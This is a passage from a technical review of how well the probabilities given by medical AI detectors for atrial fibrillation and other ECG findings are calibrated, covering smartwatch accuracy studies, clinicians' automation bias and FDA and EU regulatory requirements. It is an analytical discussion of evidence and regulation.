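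Part of this comes from grouping segments by their true label, as with the seizure detectors. The published figures imply that the corrected network's average confidence was about 70% in both groups. It labelled 95% of the non-AF segments correctly but only 36% of the AF segments, so it looks underconfident on non-AF segments and overconfident on AF segments. Over all segments, average confidence was about 71% and accuracy about 73%.

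The 36% is still a serious problem for anyone using the labels, because the version with the lowest ECE missed nearly two-thirds of the AF segments, while the plain network missed one-third. Isotonic regression lowered many AF probabilities below 0.5, which changed those segments' labels. It hardly changed the ranking of the segments, so a clinic using this version would find far less AF at the 0.5 cut-off but could recover the missed segments by lowering it.

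All the versions look worse on NLL. The isotonic version scored 0.734, better than the plain network's 1.153. But 38% of the test segments were AF, so giving every segment an AF probability of 0.38 would score 0.66, which is better than either.

Calling an AF detector "calibrated" therefore means little without stating the measure, how the segments were grouped and who was tested. The ECE of 0.048 comes from 15 bins and 24 people, only five of whom supplied the non-AF segments. It does not show how well calibrated the detector is on ECGs, on other patients or for AF labels alone. A developer who reports only the most favourable measure could present either the plain or the corrected network as the better one.

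### Several diagnoses on one ECG

A standard hospital ECG lasts about ten seconds and shows the heart from 12 angles, called leads. Vranken, Van De Leur and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, tested six methods of estimating uncertainty on three collections with more than 500,000 such ECGs. In a simulation, the software's accuracy rose as it referred more of its uncertain ECGs to a physician. Cardiologists also agreed less often on these uncertain ECGs, so a referred ECG may need more than one reader, as with the ambiguous sleep epochs.

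Their networks gave each ECG a single label, but a patient can have AF and a conduction fault at the same time. A network that allows for this replaces the softmax function with a separate yes-or-no probability for each diagnosis:

pₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ))

where zₖ is the raw score for diagnosis k. These probabilities do not have to add up to one. All of them can be high, or all of them can be low if the ECG shows something that the network has never learned. Each diagnosis also has its own calibration, so AF probabilities can be accurate while those for another condition are far too high.

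Barandas and colleagues studied nine labels, including AF, normal sinus rhythm and ST elevation, a change that can indicate a heart attack. They trained networks on a Chinese collection of ECGs and tested them on held-out ECGs from that collection and on collections from Georgia in the United States and from Germany. A single network's F1 score was 0.826 on the Chinese ECGs, 0.715 on the American ones and 0.567 on the German ones. An ensemble of 15 networks scored 0.856, 0.736 and 0.559. The researchers found that ensembles gave the most robust uncertainty estimates, but that current methods still struggle when the data change.

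Because of the base rates in these collections, moving a network from one collection to another can affect each of nine probabilities differently. The table shows the results of applying the correction described for seizure detectors to a network that is perfectly calibrated on the Chinese ECGs.

| Label | Share of Chinese ECGs | Share of German ECGs | Network's probability | Corrected for the German ECGs |
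|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 17.8% | 7.5% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| ST elevation | 3.2% | 0.14% | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Normal sinus rhythm | 13.4% | 89.3% | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The correction assumes that each label means the same thing in both countries. This is doubtful for normal sinus rhythm, where the difference is so large that labelling habits probably explain part of it. Even so, no single temperature could correct all three probabilities in this example, because two are too high and the other is too low.

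An ECE averaged over the nine labels would hide much of this, because a few badly wrong probabilities for a rare label such as ST elevation barely change the average. The same problem occurs with rare seizures.

Calibrating each label separately does not give the probability that the whole report is right. If a network assigns nine labels with 95% confidence each and its errors are independent, all nine are right only 63% of the time. The errors are probably related, because one noisy recording can spoil several labels, so a hospital would have to count how often whole reports are right. Barandas and colleagues add up the uncertainty of the nine labels to decide which ECGs to reject, which also treats the labels as independent. The total is reasonable for ranking ECGs, but it is not a probability of error.

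Researchers often train newer 12-lead ECG models on large collections before adapting them to particular diagnoses. *Position* (2026) calls for changes in how researchers evaluate such models. It surveys published work and records whether each study reports results for each diagnosis or only in aggregate. Studies should also report calibration for each diagnosis, because a cardiologist can't judge from an average whether to believe a particular AF probability.

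The clearest recent calibration result for an ECG model comes from the heart-pump study by Ozek and colleagues, which needed only one Platt correction because it covered a single condition. A network with nine diagnoses would need nine corrections, each fitted on enough local patients with that diagnosis. This is realistic for AF, which has 1,514 cases in the German collection, but ST elevation has only 28.

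## Atrial fibrillation devices that can answer "unclassified"

Most consumer devices for detecting AF show a label and no probability, so a smartwatch owner cannot recalibrate the output the way a hospital can when it sees an ECG network's probabilities. Calibration still affects the label through thresholds that the user never sees.

Suppose a watch computes a probability of AF and shows "AF" above 0.95, "normal" below 0.05 and "unclassified" in between. If the software is overconfident, a reading that should get 0.80 may get 0.96, and the user sees "AF" instead of "unclassified". If it is underconfident, clear readings become "unclassified". *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* notes that automatic labels are conservative because a false diagnosis of AF could have severe consequences, so many readable ECGs come back as inconclusive. An inconclusive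 result defers the decision to the wearer, who has to choose whether to record again, ask a doctor or do nothing.

### The Masimo W1

The Masimo W1 is a wristwatch that records a 30-second ECG while the wearer touches its rim with the other hand. In *Clinical evaluation of a spot-check ECG for the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation*, Lambert, Ganji and colleagues (2026) enrolled 356 people at four American sites and compared the watch's labels with a doctor's reading of a 12-lead ECG. Some of the authors work for Masimo, and one of the sites belonged to the company.

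| Rhythm on the 12-lead ECG | Labelled normal | Labelled AF | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 168 | 0 | 1 | 169 |
| AF | 1 | 148 | 16 | 165 |

Of the 165 people with AF, 149 got a definite label, and 148 of those labels were right. The published sensitivity of 99.3% is based on only those 149 people. The watch correctly identified AF in 89.7% of all 165, a figure the paper reports separately as the "AF detection probability".

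Sixteen of the 17 unclassified readings came from people with AF, so a clinic that reviewed every unclassified ECG could have caught 164 of the 165 cases, with one unnecessary review. Without follow-up, those 16 cases would be missed.

The table also leaves some people out. Lambert and colleagues did not enrol anyone with a pacemaker, an implanted defibrillator or an earlier diagnosis of another arrhythmia. After the recordings, they excluded 22 participants:

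- 14 had a heart rate outside the range in which the watch gives a label, which is 50 to 100 beats a minute for a normal rhythm and 50 to 150 for AF.
- Six had recordings that the watch labelled as noise.
- Two had another rhythm.

On the day of the test, 178 participants were in AF, so 13 of the 22 must have had it. If the watch labeled none of those 13 as AF, as its design implies, it detected 148 of the 178 cases, or 83%.

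### What "no false alarms" allows

The watch raised no false alarms in the 168 normal readings that it classified, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.8%. This is the approximate 95% upper limit, 3/n, for an event that never occurs in n independent trials. A device with a 1.8% false alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 168 readings, because 0.982¹⁶⁸ is about 0.05. The paper gives a higher limit of 2.2% because its confidence interval is two-sided.

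In the study, almost half of the participants had AF, so a false alert rate of 1.8% would mean about three false alerts and 148 correct ones. If only 2% of 10,000 people had AF, the watch would detect 179 of the 200 cases but also raise 175 false alerts among the other 9,800 people, so only about 51% of alerts would be correct. The next table gives the share of correct alerts for other combinations, assuming that the watch detects 89.7% of cases.

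| Share of people with AF | False alarm rate 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (as in the study) | >99% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 99% | 95% | 85% |
| 2% | 95% | 79% | 51% |

The true rate may be far below 1.8%, but 168 readings are too few to show which column applies. The readings were probably also easy, because the participants without AF seem to have been young. The paper gives their average age as 66, but that cannot be right if the AF group averaged 74 and everyone together averaged 56, which would imply an average of about 38. Screening usually targets people over 65, who more often have the extra beats that resemble AF.

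The chance that someone with an unclassified reading has AF also depends on the base rate. In the study, 94% of the people with an unclassified reading had AF. At a base rate of 2%, the same watch would leave about 77 of 10,000 people unclassified, and only 19 of them (25%) would have AF. This estimate is fragile because only one normal reading in the study went unclassified.

Repeated use increases the chance of a false alarm. If a person without AF recorded 170 ECGs in a year, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would give a 16% chance of at least one false alert, assuming independent errors.

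A specificity of 100% is hard to interpret without knowing how many normal recordings were tested. In October 2026 Masimo announced a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 100% for a different AF feature, based on the pulse signal from its Radius VSM monitor. EconoTimes' *Masimo Says FDA Cleared AFib Detection for Radius VSM Monitor* points out that the company gave no study size or confidence interval. If the test included only 20 normal recordings, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%, whereas 1,000 recordings would rule out a rate much above 0.3%.

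### How other devices count readings without a label

Other studies show larger gaps between the two ways of counting. In *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch*, a 2022 study of a Withings watch, 20 of the 100 people with AF got the label "noise" or "other". *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* describes a test of the Apple Watch on patients awaiting cardioversion, an electric shock to restore a normal rhythm. The watch could not classify 27.9% of their first recordings.

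Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, followed people who had undergone ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop AF. Two specialists read the first 1,093 Apple Watch ECGs that patients sent in. The watch had labelled 475 of them AF and 276 normal, and left 342 (31%) without either label. The AF labels were right 96% of the time, and 52% of the unlabelled ECGs also showed AF. By these figures, about 640 of the ECGs showed AF, and the watch labelled about 456 of those correctly.

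| Device and patients | Sensitivity if unlabelled readings are left out | If they count as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Masimo W1 | 99.3% | 89.7% |
| Withings watch | 96.3% | 77% |
| Apple Watch, before cardioversion | 94.6% (with repeat recordings) | 66.2% |
| Apple Watch, after ablation | At least 97% | About 71% |

The table can't be used to rank the devices because the patients differed too much. People in the ablation trial were also more likely to send in ECGs labelled AF, inconclusive or high heart rate than normal ones. The trial's other totals imply that the watch left only about 13% of all their recordings unlabelled. After 89% of the unlabelled readings, the patient recorded another ECG on the same day, and the watch labelled 69% of these repeats. Counting every unlabelled reading as a missed case therefore understates the performance of a device whose users try again.

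Leaving these readings out can make a device look more accurate than it is, because labels are not missing at random. In the ablation trial, 119 of the ECGs without a rhythm label were marked "high heart rate", and 57% of these showed AF. The W1 study excluded people with heart rates outside the watch's range. Lambert and colleagues compare their inconclusive rate of 5% with the 12.2% to 19.7% reported by makers of similar watches. But 37 of their 356 participants (10%) got no rhythm label once out-of-range and noisy readings are included, so the comparison is fair only if the other makers left out the same kinds of reading.

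*Comparative Evaluation of Consumer Wearable Devices for Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, published in 2025, used the first good-quality measurement from each of four devices. All four detected every case of AF, but each was tested on only 27 to 30 cases. The Apple Watch wrongly labelled two of 91 normal readings as AF (2.2%). At that rate and a base rate of 2%, fewer than half of its alerts would be correct, even with perfect sensitivity. The W1's upper limit of 1.8% is therefore plausible for this kind of device.

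Unclassified results create more work when a device screens many people. *Performance of a Mobile Single-Lead Electrocardiogram Technology for Atrial Fibrillation Screening* tested the handheld KardiaMobile recorder on 1,500 people in Ethiopia. The software reached a decision for 78% of them after one recording and 87% after two, so about 195 people would still have needed a human reader. A cardiologist could decide from a single recording for 97% of participants.

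Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, pooled 18 studies and found a similar advantage for human readers. Sensitivity was 86% for the software and 96% for trained staff, with almost equal specificity (94% and 95%). The software's results varied widely between studies, perhaps partly because researchers counted inconclusive readings differently.

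### Doctors who can see the label

Human review is less dependable than the pooled figure suggests. In a British screening study of people aged 65 and over, a nurse and an algorithm selected the ECGs that might show AF, and two cardiologists read them independently. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* reports only moderate agreement between the cardiologists, with a kappa of 0.58 for individual ECGs and 0.48 for people. These were doubtful cases, the kind that a device's "unclassified" label would also send to a doctor.

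Doctors usually see the automatic label as well, and it can sway them, an effect called automation bias. In *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, Avidan, Weizman and colleagues (2026) gave 196 primary care physicians in Israel 40 Apple Watch ECGs with the watch's label attached. Half of the ECGs showed AF and half a normal rhythm, and the label was wrong for half of each group. The physicians recognised 74% of the AF recordings and 75% of the normal ones.

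A wrong label multiplied the odds of misreading an AF recording by 32 and of misreading a normal one by 16.5. For AF, this is consistent with error rates of roughly 3% with a correct label and 49% with a wrong one. Not all of the difference is automation bias, because ECGs that the software misclassifies are probably harder for people to read too. The physicians never read the ECGs without a label, so the two effects can't be separated. Regular practice with such ECGs roughly halved the odds of error, but years of clinical experience and self-rated confidence did not help.

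An older experiment separates the effect of the label from the difficulty of the ECG. Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, had 30 junior doctors, half of them training in cardiology, read the same 100 ECGs three times:

1. With no computer diagnosis.
2. With one computer diagnosis, which was deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs.
3. With four possible diagnoses, one of which was right.

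When the single diagnosis was wrong, the doctors were much less accurate than they were with no computer diagnosis. The cardiology trainees accepted 31% of the wrong diagnoses and the other doctors accepted 42%, while both groups accepted nearly 90% of the correct ones. The doctors' confidence in their answers was only weakly related to whether those answers were right.

Showing doctors four possible diagnoses worked better overall than showing one, and the odds of a correct reading were more than four times those with no diagnosis. This supports showing several possible labels, as conformal prediction does. However, the experiment favoured that format because the right answer was always on the list and the doctors only had to pick it. Every doctor also did the four-option round last, so having read the same ECGs twice before may have helped, though they had no feedback between rounds.

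Physicians do override automated labels in routine work. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) found that physicians had changed 31% of 159,630 reports from a Los Angeles hospital. The share fell from 42% in 2011–2012 to 18% in 2023. Better software or growing reliance on it could explain the fall, but the study had no independent diagnosis to distinguish between them. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 25% of reports, compared with 42% for those with 16 to 23 years.

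*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted an incorrect automatic diagnosis of AF in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Putting a number beside the label

A displayed probability could help if it made readers more careful with doubtful labels. *SPICED-ACS* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues, 2019) tested this with ECGs from suspected heart attacks. In an online survey, 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff judged 36 ECGs, 12 of which showed a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Most of the ECGs came with a randomly generated "certainty index" for that diagnosis.

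By the paper's own counts, readings were correct less often with an index (1,868 of 2,535, or 74%) than without one (574 of 727, or 79%), although the paper concludes that the index improved accuracy. The figures for each level follow from the published odds ratios.

| Certainty index shown | Readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 79% |
| Low (0–20%) | 815 | 81% |
| Medium (30–60%) | 906 | 75% |
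| High (80–100%) | 814 | 65% |

Readers did no better with a fitting index than with a misleading one, which does not support the explanation that high numbers led them to see heart attacks that were not there. The counts also work out at eight to ten ECGs per person at each level, which suggests that everyone saw the same index on the same ECG. If so, the ECGs with a high index may have been harder to read. Because the numbers were random, the experiment could not show what effect a calibrated probability would have.

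A detector's average confidence can closely match its accuracy even when it is fairly confident in its wrong labels. Kwon, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Approaches to Detect Atrial Fibrillation Using Photoplethysmographic Signals*, built an AF detector that gives physicians a confidence level with each label. One of their two networks was right 97.6% of the time, and its average confidence was about 98.1%. Its average confidence was 98.6% for correct labels and 79% for wrong ones. A physician would have to treat 79% as a warning, although it sounds fairly sure.

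Research outside ECG reading also gives reasons for doubt. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging saw risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. Asking doctors to think about their trust in the software may not be enough either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians who were asked to do this made the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for ten others. The difference could easily be due to chance in such a small study.

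None of these experiments compared clinicians' decisions with calibrated and uncalibrated probabilities for the same ECGs, so they do not show that calibrated probabilities improve ECG reading. De Jong and colleagues reached a similar view in their review of EEG and ECG methods and called for research on how people use a model's uncertainty in the clinic.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) comes closest to the missing comparison, though it didn't use ECGs. It tested people's decisions with an uncalibrated model, a calibrated one, and a calibrated one whose displayed probabilities were corrected using prospect theory. This theory describes how people misjudge probabilities, for example by giving too much weight to small ones. Decisions improved with the correction, so the most useful number to display may differ from the calibrated one. The paper also cites a survey experiment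 in which overstated confidence made people more accurate because it encouraged them to follow good advice. In medicine, overstated confidence would also encourage people to follow wrong labels.

The reader's calibration may also matter. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalysed data on radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. This is an association from one main analysis, but it is a reason to test whether giving ECG readers feedback on their own accuracy helps them decide when to overrule a label.

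## What medical device regulators ask for

The binding American and European rules for EEG and ECG software require evidence of accuracy, which in practice usually means error rates such as sensitivity and specificity. They do not explicitly require manufacturers to prove that a product's probabilities are calibrated before anyone relies on them, and they let manufacturers keep those probabilities hidden.

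The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most EEG and ECG software is in Class II, the middle one. A company can usually sell a Class II device after a "510(k)" review, in which the FDA checks that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing similar exists, the company can make a De Novo request. When the FDA grants one, it creates a new device category and sets "special controls" that every later product in that category must meet.

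### Software that flags a heart condition

The regulation 21 CFR 870.2380 covers "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". The classification began with a De Novo request for Viz HCM, which checks 12-lead ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), a thickening of the heart muscle. FDA's *CDRH New* lists the formal classification order under September 10, 2026. The order took effect the next day, although the classification had applied since August 2023 (Blankenship, 2026, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*).

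The FDA regulation 21 CFR 870.2380 covers software that suggests the likelihood of a single condition so that a doctor can decide whether to order more tests. It excludes software that detects arrhythmias, so a detector for atrial fibrillation (AF) needs another route to the market. The regulation does cover software that predicts the risk of future AF, according to the product codes in *21 CFR 870.2380*, a page from the consultancy Innolitics, which republishes FDA records.

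FDA's *Product Classification* allows software that looks for coronary artery disease to report the "presence, absence, or likelihood" of the disease, and "likelihood" does not have to mean a number.

The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets out the special controls. The right-hand column of the table describes what each control would mean for a device that shows a probability.

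| Special control | What the manufacturer must do | Bearing on a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Use real-world data from representative patients, independent of the training data, with enough cases in important subgroups to estimate performance in each | Could reveal subgroups in which the probabilities are wrong |
| Range of inputs | Show that the output is consistent over the full range of inputs | Tests stability, which a badly calibrated model can also have |
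| Performance goals | Justify the pass marks by the risks of follow-up testing | Affects how many false alerts are acceptable |
| Performance measures | Report objective measures, "e.g." sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, including results by site, demographic group and recording system | Permits calibration figures without requiring them |
| Test sites | Include at least three geographically diverse sites that supplied no training data | Could show whether a probability means the same thing in different hospitals |
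| Software | Describe the algorithm, test it in its intended system, analyse hazards, and explain the effects of recording hardware and the checks on signal quality | Covers poor signals but not excessive confidence in them |
| Human factors | Assess the risk that users will misinterpret the output | Could cover a misleading percentage on a screen |
| Labelling | State the test results, expected minimum performance and limitations, warn against ruling out disease, and explain how to interpret the output | Could tell users what a score means |

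The human factors control comes closest to a calibration requirement. If a screen shows "70% likelihood" but only 20 of every 100 patients with that result have the condition, users could misinterpret the result, and an FDA reviewer could reasonably ask for evidence about that risk.

Viz HCM shows a flag without a percentage. In its usability test, all 16 clinical users understood the flag and said they would not rely on it for a diagnosis. The FDA's summary does not mention whether anyone asked them how often a flag would be right.

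### How Viz HCM met the controls

The main test of Viz HCM used ECGs from 291 patients with HCM and 2,905 without it. The software flagged 199 of the patients with HCM (68.4% sensitivity) and 25 of those without it (99.1% specificity). In the study, 199 of the 224 flags (89%) were correct.

The summary gives the chance that a flag is correct, the positive predictive value (PPV), as 13.7% rather than 89%, based on an assumed hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) prevalence of two in 1,000 patients. A seizure detector trained on balanced data needs the same base-rate correction, but applied to a probability instead of a flag. A regulator that asks for PPV at a realistic base rate is therefore already asking for one calibrated number, an average for all flagged patients.

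The test also shows how much latitude the special controls allow. The three "geographically diverse" sites were all in Massachusetts, two in the Boston area and one in Salem. Even so, sensitivity ranged from 57.5% in Salem to 73.9% at one of the Boston hospitals, while specificity stayed near 99% at all three. According to the benefit-risk assessment, specificity is high enough to address the risk of false negatives, but specificity measures only false positives. The required warning against using the software to rule out HCM is important because the software missed nearly a third of cases.

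### Tempus ECG-PH and the hidden score

On August 21, 2026, the FDA cleared Tempus ECG-PH, which looks for signs of pulmonary hypertension, or high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The company's summary, which the FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter, describes how the software processes a ten-second ECG:

1. It checks the format and quality of the recording.
2. A machine-learning model, fixed before release, calculates what the summary calls an "uncalibrated risk score" from the ECG and the patient's age and sex.
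3. The software compares the score with a threshold.
4. It returns "Elevated PH Risk Detected", "Elevated PH Risk Not Detected" or a message that the recording is unclassifiable.

The doctor never sees the score. A patient just above the threshold gets the same message as one far above it.

Two earlier Tempus products work in the same way. Tempus ECG-Low EF looks for weak pumping of the heart, and a description reproduced by Innolitics refers to an uncalibrated score and a threshold. Tempus ECG-AF estimates whether a patient is at increased risk of AF within 12 months, and Innolitics reports that it compares an uncalibrated score with thresholds. A doctor might treat a 12-month risk of 3% very differently from a risk of 30%, but both could appear as "increased risk".

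Tempus ECG-PH had a sensitivity of 87.9% and a specificity of 71.5%. The company required the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals to exceed 70% for sensitivity and 60% for specificity. At an assumed prevalence of 5.6% among the intended patients, 15.5% of positive results and 99.0% of negative results are correct. The summary contains no calibration curve, ECE or Brier score.

The next table shows the same error rates at other base rates. The 5.6% row matches the published figures, and the other rows are calculated. *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026) gives the prevalence of pulmonary hypertension as about 1% in the general population and up to 10% in adults over 65.

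| Share of patients with pulmonary hypertension | Patients flagged per 1,000 | Share of flags that are right | Share of negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 291 | 3% | 99.8% |
| 5.6% | 318 | 15.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 344 | 26% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 404 | 44% | 95.9% |

A clinic that knows its own base rate could use a device's sensitivity and specificity to work out the average probability that a flagged patient has the condition, without seeing any scores. This works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same from clinic to clinic, which the subgroup results in Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-PH* give reason to doubt.

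The device is intended to detect an average lung artery pressure above 20 mmHg, but the 87.9% sensitivity covers only patients at 25 mmHg or more, or with a clearly abnormal heart ultrasound. Including everyone above 20 mmHg lowers sensitivity to 82.7%. The difference comes from 129 patients with pressures between 20 and 25 mmHg, of whom the software flagged 74, or 57%. A clinic with many mild cases would therefore miss more of them than it would expect from the 87.9% figure.

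The study also seems to have left out some of the patients who were hardest to classify. On ultrasound, doctors estimate pressure in the lung arteries from the speed of blood leaking back through a heart valve. A speed above 3.4 metres per second counted as pulmonary hypertension, and 2.8 or less could count as normal. Patients with speeds between these values and no direct pressure measurement fit neither group. The outside test of the spike detector SpikeNet2 had a similar gap.

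### Smartwatches, clinic ECGs and EEG

A watch that records an ECG and checks it for AF falls under 21 CFR 870.2345, *Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use*. FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) established this rule and placed such software in Class II. The rule is binding and specifies performance measures more definitely than the rule for notification software. Manufacturers must report sensitivity and either specificity or PPV, but they need not report calibration.

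The choice between specificity and PPV matters because PPV depends on how common AF is among the participants. The rule also doesn't specify how to count unclassified readings. In the Masimo W1 study, sensitivity was either 99.3% or 89.7%, depending on how they were counted.

Because the user is not a doctor, the rule requires usability testing. According to *Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, this testing aims to show that users can correctly interpret the output and know when to seek medical care. This is a sensible test for an "unclassified" result. Software that checks the optical pulse signal for irregular rhythms has its own Class II regulation, described in AGORA's *Photoplethysmograph analysis software for over-the-counter use*, which also requires clinical performance testing.

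Software that interprets ECGs in clinics usually enters the market under older product codes for Holter analysis and 12-lead interpretation. Innolitics' *Cardiology AI* counts 48 cleared devices that apply machine learning to ECGs, out of 97 heart devices in all, and describes the interpretation programs as successors to decades-old software. Equivalence to an older program is a weak test of the new program's probabilities, because the older one may have produced only labels.

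Software that detects seizures or scores sleep from EEG usually goes through a 510(k) review under 21 CFR 882.1400, the general regulation for EEG machines. The regulation puts the equipment in Class II but specifies no accuracy measures for software, so the evidence depends largely on the earlier device a company chooses for comparison and on what FDA reviewers request. Companies commonly report how often the software agrees with a panel of experts, with separate figures for events the panel marked and for stretches of recording it did not mark.

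Scoring software by its agreement with the majority of experts does not measure whether it recognises doubtful cases. A company that already pays several experts to label its test recordings could, at little extra cost, compare the software's probabilities with the share of experts who chose each label, as Bakker and colleagues did for sleep stages.

### FDA guidance on AI

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on devices with AI-enabled software functions. It recommends how companies should design, develop, deploy and maintain these devices, and what documentation they should submit. The draft covers performance in subgroups and plans for monitoring a device after its release, when new patients or equipment might make it less accurate. It also recommends reporting the uncertainty of performance estimates, for example with confidence intervals.

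This kind of uncertainty differs from a classifier's confidence. The interval around Tempus ECG-PH's sensitivity, from 85.1% to 90.3%, describes how precisely the study measured an average. A larger study would narrow it, but a doctor would still not know how likely a particular flagged patient was to have the condition.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance is not binding, and final FDA guidance is usually not binding either, because companies may meet the law in other ways. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA put the draft on its "B-list" of documents to finish if resources allowed in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The FDA announced its fiscal 2027 list on October 1, 2026, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) names AI among the priorities. This suggests that the January 2025 guidance was still a draft, although the priority could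 also refer to other AI guidance.

The FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents* lists a narrower final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for AI. Such a plan describes changes that the FDA approves in advance, which the company can then make without a new submission. The plan for Tempus ECG-PH allows the company to retrain the model on more data and to support more ECG machines, but the software may not keep learning on its own while in use. A retrained version must meet acceptance criteria based on the performance of the cleared version.

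Requiring a retrained device to maintain its sensitivity and specificity is a reasonable safeguard if the device gives only a label. If it displays a probability, retraining could leave both measures unchanged but substantially alter how often a finding displayed at 60% is actually present. The retraining plan would then also need a calibration criterion.

### Europe's two laws

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is binding. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally in Class IIa or higher, so an independent "notified body" must assess it before sale. The regulation requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy. Manufacturers must also evaluate clinical evidence, tell users about performance and remaining risks, and monitor the product after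 sale.

The regulation could support a demand for calibration, although it does not mention calibrated probabilities or prescribe sensitivity and specificity for every diagnostic program. If a product outputs "AF, 90%", the accuracy of that output arguably includes the accuracy of the 90%. A notified body could read the regulation this way, but a manufacturer could reply that the label is the diagnostic result and the number is only supplementary.

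The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Three of its articles bear on confidence:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, help users to interpret its output.
- Article 14 requires a design that allows human oversight. The people responsible must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
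- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the instructions must declare the accuracy metrics.

None of the three requires calibration, and a manufacturer could declare only sensitivity and specificity. Article 14 is still a good argument for calibration, because someone who has to decide when to override a label needs to know which labels are doubtful, and an overconfident score makes a doubtful label look reliable.

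These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act's original text gave AI in medical devices until August 2, 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending that deadline to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these requirements would not apply to them directly. For now, the Medical Device Regulation is the main European law on the accuracy of a seizure or AF detector.

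Regulators also share ten nonbinding principles for good machine learning practice. The American, Canadian and British agencies published the first version in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which brings together agencies from around the world, issued its own in January 2025. Under these principles, developers should, among other things, use representative data, keep test sets independent of training data, give users clear information, and monitor devices after release. One principle is to focus on the performance of the human and the AI together. A confidence value could affect that performance without changing any of the software's labels, but the principles do not list calibration as a requirement.

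### Does a yes-or-no device need calibrated scores?

A manufacturer of a device like Tempus ECG-PH can argue that calibrating its hidden score would change nothing, and for a fixed yes-or-no output this is largely correct. In the heart-pump study, for example, the model flagged the same patients after its scores were corrected and the threshold was adjusted to match. If a doctor sees only the flag, its error rates describe everything the device does. Together with a realistic base rate, they also give the chance that a flag is right.

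The published rate of 15.5% is an average across flagged patients, so it is a weaker guide to an individual patient's risk. Suppose the software flags 1,000 people. Of these, 800 score just above the threshold and have an 8% chance of pulmonary hypertension, while the other 200 score high and have a 45% chance. Then 154 have the condition, close to the published rate. A doctor with only 200 ultrasound appointments would find 90 cases by choosing the patients with the highest scores, but only about 31 by choosing flagged patients at random. Showing the ranking would be enough for this. The doctor would need calibrated probabilities to decide whether an 8% chance justifies a test at all, or to compare the risk with that of another condition.

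Hiding the score also prevents users from adjusting the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. At a base rate of 5.6%, the software flags nearly a third of patients. A hospital that cannot test that many is unable to raise the threshold, nor can a specialist clinic lower it to miss fewer cases. Regulators have a fair reason to accept this, since every new threshold has its own error rates and would need its own evidence. With calibrated probabilities, a hospital could at least predict those rates before changing the threshold.

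A more serious objection is that good evidence takes a lot of time and patients to collect. About 74% of the patients in the Tempus study had pulmonary hypertension, compared with the 5.6% expected in use, and 9% of the Viz HCM patients had HCM, compared with 0.2%. Studies include extra cases because finding enough among consecutive patients takes so long. To get the same number of cases that way, Tempus would have needed about 13,500 people and Viz.ai about 145,000. A company could instead correct the probabilities for the base rate, but the corrected probabilities are doubtful when a study leaves out borderline patients.

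It therefore makes sense to tie the requirement to what a device shows. If it gives only a fixed label, regulators can judge it by its error rates, provided that they count unclassified readings and use a realistic base rate. If it displays a percentage, or lets a hospital choose which cases to send to a reader, error rates at a single threshold are not enough. A seizure detector could have acceptable error rates at a threshold of 0.5 even if the labels it gave with 95% confidence were right only 60% of the time. The TRIPOD+AI guideline for research papers on such models already covers calibration. Regulators might be able to ask for calibration evidence too without new laws, since the FDA's list of performance measures only gives examples and the AI Act doesn't specify which accuracy metrics to use.

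## What reporting guidelines and professional societies ask for

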